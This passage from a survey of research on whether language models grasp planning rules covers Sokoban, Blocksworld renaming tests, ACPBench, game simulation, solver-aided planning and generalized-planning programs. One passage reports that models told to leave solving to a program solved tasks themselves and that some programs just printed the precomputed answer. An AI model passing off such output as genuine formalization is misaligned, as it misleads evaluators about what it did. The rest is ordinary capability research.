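The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini a planning tool. People had already written the Sokoban rules in PDDL, so the model only had to describe the map, and a conventional planner found the moves. This improved the results only modestly, though it should have nearly eliminated the failures if search or state tracking had been the main difficulty. The PDDL had syntax errors in just seven runs. More often it was valid but described a corridor of the wrong length, which the planner then solved.

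SokoBench therefore mainly tests counting characters in a text map, and its 25-move mark is little evidence of how far models can plan. The results with the tool also come from GPT-5-mini alone, because the other models the researchers tried first, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could not use it properly. The GPT models ran at medium reasoning effort. Monti and colleagues call the corridors a sanity check that gives only a lower bound on planning ability.

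### Losing track and misreading a rule

An illegal move in a long plan can have more than one cause. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, then tried to put disc 5 on a peg that held the smaller disc 3. The model may have applied the size rule but lost track of disc 3, or it may have written the first 22 moves from a memorised pattern without using the rule. The list of moves would look the same in both cases.

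Plotting success against plan length does little to distinguish a misread rule from random slips, because both can produce the same curve. Suppose a model has one precondition wrong, and this spoils one move in fifty. If the spoiled moves are scattered at random, the model will still solve about 82% of problems that take 10 moves, but only 13% of those that take 100. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the model knew the rules but got lost in long plans.

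A better test is to give the model the current state and ask for a single step. A model that had only lost track of the state should get the step right, while one that has misread a rule should keep making the same mistake. GPT-5.2 kept failing on some single steps for a different reason, so the experimenter also has to check what the wrong answers have in common.

Very short problems can also expose a misreading. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about a river crossing with two pairs. The excerpt includes a remark that the rule about agents is unclear. The model then moves both actors across together and treats this as a problem, although both agents are still on the starting bank and the rule allows it. The puzzle takes only five crossings, so its length probably doesn't explain the mistake.

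## Questions about the rules, asked apart from planning

An experimenter can also test whether a model understands the rules without asking for a plan. A wrong plan may come from poor search, and a correct one may never depend on the precondition being tested. A question such as "which actions are allowed now?" avoids both problems. A program can generate thousands of these questions and their answers from a PDDL file.

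### One state, ten questions

The questions below use the small Blocksworld problem from earlier, in which C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the hand is empty. Where a question needs a goal, the goal is to have A on B.

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Which actions are allowed now? | Pick up B; unstack C from A |
| Next state | What changes if the hand unstacks C from A? | Becomes true: holding C, A clear. Becomes false: C on A, C clear, hand empty |
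| Plan checking | What is the first illegal action in "unstack C from A, stack C on B, pick up A, stack A on B"? | The fourth, because B isn't clear |
| Redundant actions | What can go from "unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, put down B, pick up A, stack A on B"? | Picking up B and putting it down |
| Reachable facts | Which fact can never become true? | A on A, for example |
| Reachable actions | Which action can never become allowed? | Stack A on A, for example |
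| Landmarks | Which new fact must become true at some point in every plan? | A clear, for example |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack C from A |
| Impossible goals | Can any plan put both A and C directly on B? | No |
| Goal recognition | The hand has unstacked C and put it on the table. Is it more likely to want A on B or C on B? | A on B |

To answer the first three, a model only has to compare preconditions with a state and apply effects, so they come closest to testing knowledge of what each action requires and changes. Questions about what can ever happen, or what every plan must include, are in general as hard as planning, so a wrong answer may again reflect poor search.

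The answers survive renaming. In Mystery words, the two allowed actions are "attack b" and "feast c from a".

### Thirty-five games

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) asks four models questions like these about 35 games, including chess, checkers and Othello. General Game Playing is a research field in which a program must play an unfamiliar game from its rules alone. The rules are written in a logic notation called the Game Description Language, and a simulator can compute every correct answer from them.

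There were four tasks. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right, averaged over the games:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the state after one given move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Write the state after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
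| Choose five legal moves and write the final state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

An answer with one wrong fact gets an exact score of zero, so Świechowski and colleagues also measured overlap, which is the number of facts shared by the answer and the correct state, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct state has ten facts and the model gives nine of them plus one wrong one, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap on single moves was 0.995.

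Gemini 2.5 Pro got single moves right 95.6% of the time. At that rate it should have got about 80% of five-move sequences right, but it got 73.4%. The shortfall seems to come from the starting state. The model was given the current state in the single-move task, but for longer sequences it had to derive the starting state from the rules. After one move from that state, it was right 86.3% of the time. Its accuracy then fell by about 4% with each further move, which is close to its error rate on single moves.

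In two checkers variants on small boards, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote every next state correctly when given the current one, but got none right after one move from the starting position. In this notation, a fact disappears after each move unless some rule carries it over (in PDDL, facts stay until an action removes them). The starting state of these variants lists both black and white squares, but the rules carry over only the black ones. The white squares should therefore disappear after the first move, but the models often kept them, which made their answers wrong. An answer with twice as many squares as it should have would be expected to have an overlap of about 0.5.

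Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost points for formatting. In a game called battlebrushes, it was exactly right on 30% of five-move sequences, while the generally weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on all of them. Świechowski and colleagues partly blame the game's complex interactions, but also report that Pro repeatedly identified all the relevant facts and wrote them in the wrong syntax. Flash's perfect score makes the syntax explanation more likely.

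### The farmers' missing rules

The written rules conflicted most clearly with common sense in a trading game called farmers. Its author seems to have forgotten two rules, so a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they already hold. Because the game is still playable, the simulator applies the rules as written.

When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified these missing rules. But in the simulation tasks the models let players keep their goods, as if the rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right on 95% of single moves from the start of the game but on only 30% of five-move sequences. The missing rules probably explain part of this drop, since a player needs a few moves to acquire goods that could be lost.

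The model found the gap when asked about mistakes, but this doesn't show that it knew the rule and failed to use it. It may not have noticed the gap while simulating, before the question prompted it to look for mistakes. It may also have noticed the gap and repaired it, as a helpful human reader might, although the prompt asked for the "exact" state.

Either way, this is a better test of whether a model follows the given rules than most questions about ordinary Blocksworld. Someone who has never read the rules of Blocksworld can guess that a hand can't pick up a covered block, but nobody would guess that buying one thing makes another disappear.

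### Three ways to rename a game

For the five-move task, Świechowski and colleagues also replaced the names in three ways. Placeholders were numbered terms such as "term12". Dictionary words were nouns and compounds with unrelated meanings, such as "openvessel" for a cell and "calmcompass" for an opponent. Random strings had five to eight letters and digits, such as "AoinIj6". These are the shares of exactly correct answers:

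| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Every model scored lowest with dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep ignoring meanings that conflict with the rules, as it does with the Mystery words. Placeholders such as "term12" and "term21" have no such meanings but are easy to mix up, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with them than with random strings.

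That explanation fits QwQ-32B's results on Blocksworld, where gardening words hurt performance far more than random strings did. The compounds may also be confusing because names are easy to mix up if they share a half, as "openvessel" and "opencompass" would.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer exact answers when random strings replaced the original names, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and its average overlap rose from 0.865 to 0.898. This suggests that the model made more small mistakes but had fewer complete failures, such as answers the simulator couldn't read. GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, lost about four-fifths of its exact answers.

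The names mattered more in longer sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.9 points lower with placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18.1 points lower after ten. A slightly higher error rate on each move would produce this pattern.

### From choosing an answer to producing one

Two collections of questions from IBM cover planning domains more directly. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, wrote yes/no and multiple-choice questions of seven types about 13 domains, including Blocksworld and logistics. For a harder version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, removed the ready-made answers and added questions about the next action. The table gives o1-preview's scores in each format, and two other reasoning models' scores on the open questions:

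| Type of question | o1-preview, yes/no | o1-preview, four choices | o1-preview, open | GPT-OSS 120B, open | DeepSeek-R1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | 93% | 95% | 44% | 0% | 5% |
| Next state | 98% | 96% | 89% | 79% | 77% |
| Plan checking | 90% | 63% | 26% | 70% | 53% |
| Redundant actions | 88% | 89% | 46% | 5% | 52% |
| Reachable facts | 87% | 86% | 66% | 68% | 24% |
| Reachable actions | 73% | 85% | 12% | 13% | 1% |
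| Landmarks | 98% | 96% | 56% | 49% | 20% |
| Next action | not asked | not asked | 80% | 78% | 36% |

o1-preview was right at least 93% of the time when asked about particular actions. Kokel and colleagues conclude from the open questions that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible in a state, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. The open questions required o1-preview to list every allowed action and nothing else. With partial credit for overlap, its score on them rises from 44% to 57%.

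Length limits probably also lowered scores on the open-ended questions. Kokel and colleagues capped each answer at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT-OSS models. On the earlier multiple-choice questions, o1-preview had no cap and used an average of 5,705 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 14,000 tokens per problem in Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld tests, so the 1,000-token cap would have left it very little room to reason.

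Another problem with the plan-checking scores is that they count near misses as errors. A model had to give the position of the first illegal action, and 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one, so it was within one place of the right answer about 90% of the time. The published sample question counts positions from zero, which makes it easy to give the fifth action as number 5 instead of 4. This doesn't explain every miss, since o1-preview erred in both directions, but a model with no idea which precondition failed would rarely come so close.

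Some of o1-preview's mistakes about the next state look more like mistakes about the rules. It left out that stacking a block makes that block clear, and it answered that a planetary rover's store becomes empty when the rover sends data about a rock. But the main prompts described each domain in a few sentences of English and omitted the PDDL rules, so part of the test was guessing the rules, and a model that had learned Blocksworld's rules in training had an advantage. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL, DeepSeek-V3's next-state score rose from 76% to 88%, and its score for listing allowed actions rose from 21% to 32%.

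Questions about indirect effects, which the rules don't state explicitly, are harder still. For instance, moving a crate also moves whatever is inside it, even if the rule for moving crates mentions only the crate. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, 2025) reports that o1-preview scored only 18.4% on questions involving such effects, and that GPT-4o answered none correctly.

### How a model can plan without listing the legal actions

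GPT-OSS 120B picked an action that led closer to the goal 78% of the time, but never listed all the allowed actions. Each of these correct picks had to be an allowed action, so the model must often have been able to identify at least one.

A plan needs only one allowed action at each step. Conventional planners list every allowed action because their search might otherwise miss the only solution, but a solver with a good method can ignore most of them. In the three-block problem, such a solver never has to consider whether the hand could pick up B.

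A complete list also takes far more judgements. Ten blocks have 200 possible actions (10 ways to pick up, 10 to put down, 90 to stack and 90 to unstack). Someone who judged each one separately with 99% accuracy would get the whole list right only 13% of the time, but could carry out 40 steps without a mistake 67% of the time. In practice the gap is smaller because a solver can rule out many actions at once, such as all 90 ways to stack when the hand is empty.

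In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at choosing legal moves than at listing them. It gave a complete list of legal moves in only 15% of the positions that Świechowski and colleagues tested. When it chose five moves itself, its average overlap with the correct final position was 0.915. Any illegal move set the overlap to zero, so at least 91.5% of its sequences were entirely legal. However, these games began from the usual position and used ordinary names, so the model may have been repeating well-known openings.

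Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for a statistical explanation of the uneven scores on ACPBench Hard. They tested newer open models of up to 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model's chance of answering a question depends on one ability, θ, and one difficulty, b:

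p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Their preferred version has two abilities and two difficulties, and multiplies the results:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance of getting the first part of a question right and a 10% chance of getting the second part right will answer the whole question correctly less than 10% of the time.

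Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as judging single actions and their effects, and the second as working out what is reachable across the whole state space. The first improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while the second hardly changed. The second also mattered most where the choice between yes/no and open questions made the greatest difference. With step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered 63% of yes/no questions about reachable actions, not far above guessing, and under 3% of the open ones.

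The evidence for exactly two abilities is modest, since adding the second raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B is more persuasive, because the model could use a survey of reachable facts much better than it could produce one. Its score on open questions about these facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when the researchers supplied a complete and correct survey. A false survey lowered the score sharply, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

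This helps explain how a model can follow rules reliably and still do badly on questions about everything the rules allow. But skill with single actions isn't necessarily enough for planning. When Kokel and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 8B, on ACPBench questions, its average accuracy on yes/no questions about the training domains rose from 51% to 96%. Its score on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems rose from 24 to 44, but its score on logistics problems rose only from 14 to 15, although the training included both domains.

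### Goals that cannot be reached

To recognise an impossible goal, a solver needs an argument that covers every possible plan. In Blocksworld the argument can be short. No plan can put both A and C directly on B, because stacking A makes B no longer clear, and B can't become clear again until the hand takes A off. The same argument works in Mystery words. Once a craves b, b has lost "province", and b can regain it only through a "feast" that ends the craving. A model that could produce this argument under unfamiliar names would show that it can work out what follows from the rules, without having to find a plan.

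Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. They made these by taking solvable problems and adding to each goal one fact about which block is on which. They supplied the full PDDL rules to rule out a loose reading of "on", in which A is on B if A is on C and C is on B. With ordinary names, o1-preview called 27% of the problems impossible and wrote full plans for 54%. For the other 19%, it returned an empty plan without explanation, which the researchers counted as wrong.

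With random strings as names, o1-preview identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of 600 solvable problems impossible. These rates differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, so its verdict of "impossible" carried almost no information about whether a problem could be solved. With ordinary names, o1-preview seldom called a problem impossible, but it was always right when it did.

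The prompt for random strings included a solved example, and the ordinary prompt did not. The example might have encouraged models to expect a solution, which could have lowered the 16% figure but wouldn't explain the false alarms. These results are also old, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### From actions back to the goal

Goal recognition reverses the planning task. The solver sees some of an agent's actions and has to infer which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing. It must work out what the actions have achieved, but it does not have to search for a plan.

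Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, compared language models with a conventional method based on landmarks, the facts or actions that no plan for a goal can avoid. For each candidate goal, that method computes the share of its landmarks among the observed actions, and it picks the goal with the largest share. The researchers gave the models the PDDL rules, the starting state, the candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. In Blocksworld there were about 20 candidates per problem. The table shows how often the true goal was among those rated most likely:

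| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 63% | 53% | 43% |
| 50% | 63% | 70% | 46% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% | 41% |

A model could score well here by naming many goals, and GPT-OSS 20B partly did. Given a tenth of the actions, it named an average of 6.6 goals per problem, against 1.3 for the landmark method. Given all the actions, it named only 1.4, so its 99% score there did not come from naming many goals.

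The bottom row is the most useful for judging whether a model knows the rules, because the model is given the agent's whole plan. It only has to run about 15 actions from the starting state and check which goal holds at the end. GPT-5.4 failed in nearly a quarter of the problems. In one case it got a stack of ten blocks entirely wrong.

Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model combines new evidence with its prior beliefs. The amount of reasoning is a simpler explanation. Across the study's four domains, GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 tokens per problem, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B produced between 7,000 and 11,000. The prompt also asked for likelihoods before an explanation, so any model that didn't reason before answering had to judge the goals without first writing out how the state changed.

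Some actions were missing from the observed sequences, and the prompt didn't mention this possibility, so the remaining actions often seemed to break the rules. GPT-OSS 20B noticed this in one problem and rated every goal equally likely. Qwen 3.5-9B, the weakest model in the study, sometimes correctly pointed out an unmet precondition and then refused to answer. Both responses count as failures to recognise the goal, even though each model had checked a precondition correctly.

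All of these problems used ordinary names, and Gusmão and colleagues propose a renamed version as a next step. GPT-OSS 20B would be a good first model to test, since its near-perfect score on fully visible plans leaves little doubt that it can do the task with ordinary names.

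## Writing down the rules or a general strategy

Questions about a domain test a model's knowledge of the rules a few at a time. An experimenter can instead ask the model to write out the whole domain in a formal language and have a solver search for a plan, so the model doesn't have to choose actions or keep track of states. The experimenter can also avoid step-by-step planning by asking for a general strategy, written as a program that should solve every problem in the domain. The two tasks call for different knowledge, since a solver needs correct rules but not instructions for reaching a goal, which a strategy must provide.

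### Mystery Blocksworld with a logic solver

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, gave five models 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems to solve alone and then with a solver called Clingo. To use Clingo, the models wrote programs in Answer Set Programming, a language of logical rules. Each program described what counts as a solution, and Clingo searched for one. The model then received Clingo's output and either accepted it or rewrote the program, up to ten times. The prompt included a short guide to the language but nothing specific to planning problems.

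| Model | Alone | With solver, first program only | With solver and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 86% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 70% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 50% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini | 81.0% | 13% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 10.3% | 1% | 13.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 34% of the problems alone and 3% with the Clingo solver. So for at least 30% of the problems, it could state the rules, the starting state and the goal well enough for Clingo to find a plan, but couldn't produce one itself. It had trouble finding the plan or tracking the state on those problems, so these failures are poor evidence that it didn't understand the rules. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap on ordinary Blocksworld problems with many more blocks.

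o4-mini did worse with the solver, by about eight points. Its scores typically varied by two or three points between runs, so the loss is probably real. It could hardly have solved 81% of the problems alone without a fair grasp of the rules, which suggests that its trouble was in expressing them in this language. The revisions support this, because they raised its score from 13% to 73%. Clingo has no access to the true rules of the domain. It can only report what follows from the model's program, or why the program doesn't run, so its output couldn't have taught o4-mini what "feast" requires.

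Ishay and Lee explain the results in much the same way. In their view, a model working alone benefits from being good at direct reasoning, while a model working with a solver benefits from being good at translation, repairing programs and using feedback. They suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash gained so much because it is relatively good at writing code.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also depended heavily on the language it wrote in. Without the guide, it solved only 69% of the problems with Clingo, fewer than it solved alone. When Ishay and Lee had it write constraints in Python for a different kind of solver, it solved 98% with no guide. They think this is mainly because models see far more code of that kind in training. The planning rules were the same each time, so a low score with a solver may only mean that the model doesn't know the solver's language well.

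### What a correct plan from a solver proves

A solver exposes some mistakes in the rules better than others. Suppose a model leaves out the rule that a block must be clear to be picked up. In the earlier three-block problem, the solver could then take A out from under C. That plan fails under the real rules, which reveals the mistake. If all three blocks had started on the table, the plan would have worked despite the mistake. An unnecessary precondition is even easier to miss, because the solver can often find a plan that satisfies it.

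The model may also have found the plan itself before writing the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling tasks, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. The models had instructions to leave the solving to the program, but they did some of it themselves in 85% of the reasoning traces. In 77% of all traces, they worked out a complete answer.

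Most programs computed the answer themselves, but about 9% of those that ran used at least part of the answer from the trace, and some of these only printed it. A correct result from such a program is evidence that the model can solve the problem, but not that it can write down the rules.

Solving was least common when the models wrote Blocksworld in PDDL. Only 51% of those traces contained any solving, and it took up about 4% of the text on average. The prompts for that task already included the problem in PDDL, which may be part of the reason.

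In the scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues also replaced every name, time and place with a placeholder and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The amount of solving in the traces fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. In planning, an experimenter can get a similar effect by asking the model to write only the domain, without showing it the problem, so that it can't work out the plan first.

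### Writing a domain from a description

In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) gave models English descriptions of eight domains and asked them to write the PDDL. Two of the domains, Blocksworld and Miconic, are famous, three are obscure, and the researchers designed the other three themselves.

Two sets of rules can look different but allow the same plans, so the researchers compared plans instead of text. Let P be a set of plans for problems in the true domain, and P′ a set of plans for the same problems in the model's version. The score is the average of two shares:

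score = ½ × (share of P that works in the model's version + share of P′ that works in the true domain)

If the model leaves out preconditions, every true plan still works in its version, but some of its own plans fail in the true domain. If it adds preconditions that don't belong, its own plans all work in the true domain, but some true plans fail in its version. A perfect score requires every plan from each domain to work in the other.

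GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 54% and wrote a perfect domain in 17 of 160 runs. The researchers then gave the model feedback when a plan that should have worked failed in its version, or when one of its own plans skipped a necessary action. They also tried several pieces of feedback at a time and continued from the most promising result. The average rose to 71%, and 34 runs were perfect, including at least one in every domain.

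Familiarity seems to have mattered for the first drafts. Without feedback, GPT-5-mini averaged 76% on the two famous domains and 41% on the three that the researchers had designed. With feedback and search, it averaged 71% on the famous domains and 75% on the new ones. The new domains may just have been harder to get right at first, but the model could handle them with help. Because the feedback contained information about the true rules, the improvement shows that GPT-5-mini could learn from its mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model had understood the description from the start.

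Even in Blocksworld, it wrote a perfect version in only 4 of 20 runs without feedback. That rate is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, but the two tests differ. Oswald and colleagues didn't require their descriptions to state every precondition and effect, so the model may have had to guess some. Ishay and Lee's models also needed only one working plan per problem, which an imperfect set of rules can often provide.

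### One program for every problem

Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) tested for a general strategy in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a domain and two example problems in PDDL, then asked it to summarise the domain, propose a strategy that needed no search, and implement it as a Python program. If the program failed on a training problem, they gave GPT-4 the error and let it correct its code, up to four times.

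The researchers did this ten times for each of seven domains. They then repeated the experiment with labels such as "predicate1" and "operator1" in place of all the names. The table gives the average share of test problems that the programs solved:

| Domain | Ordinary names | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forest (hiking across a grid) | 100% | 11% |
| Delivery (taking newspapers to addresses) | 90% | 10% |
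| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 90% | 10% |
| Ferry (shipping cars between islands) | 80% | 0% |
| Heavy (stacking items by weight) | 60% | 0% |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 10% | 0% |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 1% | 0% |

Nearly every program solved either all the test problems or none, so each figure is roughly the chance that GPT-4 wrote a correct program, which it almost never did without names.

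This is weaker evidence about GPT-4's grasp of the rules than it appears. Renaming a single problem removes nothing a planner needs. But a general program must also work on problems the model hasn't seen, and the model can use the original names to guess what those will be like. In Heavy, each item can only go on top of a heavier one, so the heaviest has to go into the box first. From the word "heavier", the model can infer that the items can be ranked by weight, which the rules don't state. The examples might have revealed this, but Silver and colleagues showed GPT-4 at most about ten facts of each kind per problem.

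In Miconic, object names help too. A floor called "f1_b1" belongs to building b1. Without such names, a model has to infer which floors share a building from facts about which floor is above which.

GPT-4's failures with ordinary names also had several causes. In Spanner, it often treated the corridor as two-way, although the links in the example problems ran only one way. This was an error about the problems rather than about what the actions do. In Miconic, it usually proposed a workable strategy of moving each lift to the bottom and then sweeping up and down, but its code often failed to put the floors in order.

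### Strategy without rule-following

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in August 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. At each step, their programs received the current state and a list of the legal actions, and chose an action. If a program crashed or chose an illegal action, the surrounding code picked a random legal one instead. The planning system then worked out the next state.

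A program in this test therefore never has to check a precondition or apply an effect. The wrapper guarantees that every plan is legal, so the score measures the quality of the strategy rather than the model's ability to follow the rules. The model still needs some idea of what the actions achieve to write a useful strategy.

The best programs solved all 90 test problems in each of six domains: Blocksworld, Ferry, Miconic, Satellite, Spanner and Transport. They solved 11 in Childsnack, 12 in Rovers and none in Floortile or Sokoban. Across all ten domains they solved 563 of 900 problems, slightly more than the 557 solved by LAMA, a leading conventional planner that had 30 minutes for each problem.

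The failure in Sokoban is weak evidence of misunderstanding, because the game is PSPACE-complete, so a fast program that solves every level probably doesn't exist. The failure in Floortile is more clearly one of strategy, since Chen and colleagues think finding some plan there is tractable.

The perfect score in Transport, on the other hand, probably overstates the model's ability. Some of the program's plans there had costs up to 100 times higher than LAMA's. The researchers examined such poor plans and found that programs sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. A lorry that moves at random for long enough can still deliver its packages. In Spanner, an agent that walks past a tool it needs can't go back for it, so the perfect score there is better evidence of a sound strategy.

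### Why removing the names did less harm

Chen and colleagues also replaced every name with a symbol such as "p2" or "o1". The programs still solved every problem in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner. They did better than before in Rovers and worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. The researchers then had the models write programs that estimate how far a state is from the goal, for use in a conventional search. With symbols in place of names, searches using these estimates solved at least three more problems in three domains and at least three fewer in two.

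GPT-4, by contrast, wrote no successful programs for Ferry, Miconic or Spanner once the names were removed. Chen and colleagues see their result as a challenge to the view that models rely on word meanings and memorised solutions. Newer models probably account for part of the difference, but the way the researchers chose the programs may also contribute.

Silver and colleagues averaged over all ten of GPT-4's attempts at each domain. Chen and colleagues had each of their three models write ten programs per domain, and kept whichever of the 30 did best on small training problems. If each program independently had a 10% chance of being correct, at least one of the 30 would be correct 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Removing the names could therefore have made correct programs much rarer without lowering the final score.

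Ordinary names do seem to have made the task easier. With them, the best programs for Miconic, Spanner and Transport came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't a reasoning model and wrote each program in under five seconds. With symbols, the best programs for these domains came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which took between one and seven minutes. In Blocksworld, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the best program even with symbols. This evidence is only a hint, because the selection also favoured programs that ran quickly.

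### Checking the strategy before the code

A wrong program may come from a bad strategy or a programming mistake. To separate the two, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had a model write its strategy as pseudocode, a detailed outline in ordinary language. The model then followed the outline to write plans for a few small problems, and VAL checked the plans. If a plan failed, the model had to identify the faulty part of the outline and correct it before writing any Python.

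In one logistics example, the outline had a truck take a package to the airport and then loaded the package straight onto a plane. After VAL's feedback, the model wrote that the package was still in the truck and had to be at the plane's location first, and it added the missing step. It had left a precondition out of its strategy but could apply it once the feedback showed where the plan had failed.

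With DeepSeek-V3.2, the method solved an average of 82% of the test problems across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test problem. Stein and colleagues read these programs and confirmed that they would work on every problem the test generators could produce. This check can establish far more than a list of correct plans, because it covers problems of any size. It doesn't show where the strategy came from, because a model may have learned one for a well-known domain in training. The researchers also report good results on disguised domains that weren't in the training data, which makes memorisation less likely.

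### Learning the rules by playing

All these tests give the model a description of the domain, but ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions. A player has to try actions, see what changes, and work out the rules and the goal.

When the foundation presented the games in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of them and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

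These scores are good evidence that current models can cope with unfamiliar rules, since nobody tells them what the actions do. They are less useful for measuring understanding on its own, because a player also has to explore and plan well. A player can't learn what an important action does if it never tries it, and may still fail to find a winning sequence after working out every rule. It might also get through some levels by trial and error with only a partial grasp of the rules. The setup also matters a great deal, since GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by about 30 points.

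*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge of the rules separately from success, though with older models. In its system, GPT-4o proposes preconditions and effects, tries out plans, and revises the rules when an action fails. The study compared the resulting rules with the true ones, using a score that is 100 for a complete match and falls if the model omits parts or adds wrong ones.

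In Overcooked-AI, a game about cooks who have to work together, GPT-4o won every time when it chose the actions itself. The rules it wrote down in a single attempt scored 68, and a planner that used them never won. GPT-4o could therefore play well without being able to write a complete set of rules. The comparison favours playing, because GPT-4o got feedback during the game but none on its written rules. With repeated attempts and feedback, PSALM-V reached 100 on the rules and won every game.

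The opposite happened when Zhu and colleagues had the system stack blocks with a real robot arm. It recovered the Blocksworld rules perfectly in all three tasks but achieved only two-thirds of the goals on average, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out an action. Researchers could use the same approach with ARC-AGI-3 by having a model write down a game's rules after playing it, then checking the rules' predictions for moves the model hasn't tried.

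## Internal activity and implied maps

The rules a model writes down are output, like its plans and answers. If understanding a domain means having an internal model of it, the most direct evidence is inside the network. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), researchers can record the model's internal activity as it works and alter that activity to see whether the answer changes. They can also work out what picture of the world the model's outputs imply.

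### Reading a representation and changing it

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector for "attack" mostly reflects the word itself at first, but in a Mystery problem, later layers could add information about what "attack" requires and changes.

At each layer, the model represents a word as a vector. Researchers compare two of these representations by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple formula that predicts a fact from the vector, such as whether a block is clear.

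A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers change the vector while the model runs (called steering) and see whether the output changes as expected. They also need a control, such as a random change of the same size, because any disturbance can affect an answer.

### The same action under different names

Kharlapenko and colleagues used these methods on QwQ-32B, which solved 96% of their four-block problems with ordinary names. Their main experiments used fifteen replacement vocabularies, one of them made of random strings. They left that one out of the internal analysis because QwQ-32B had recognised Blocksworld despite the disguise. With the other fourteen, the model solved between 5% and 48% of the problems, and 25% on average.

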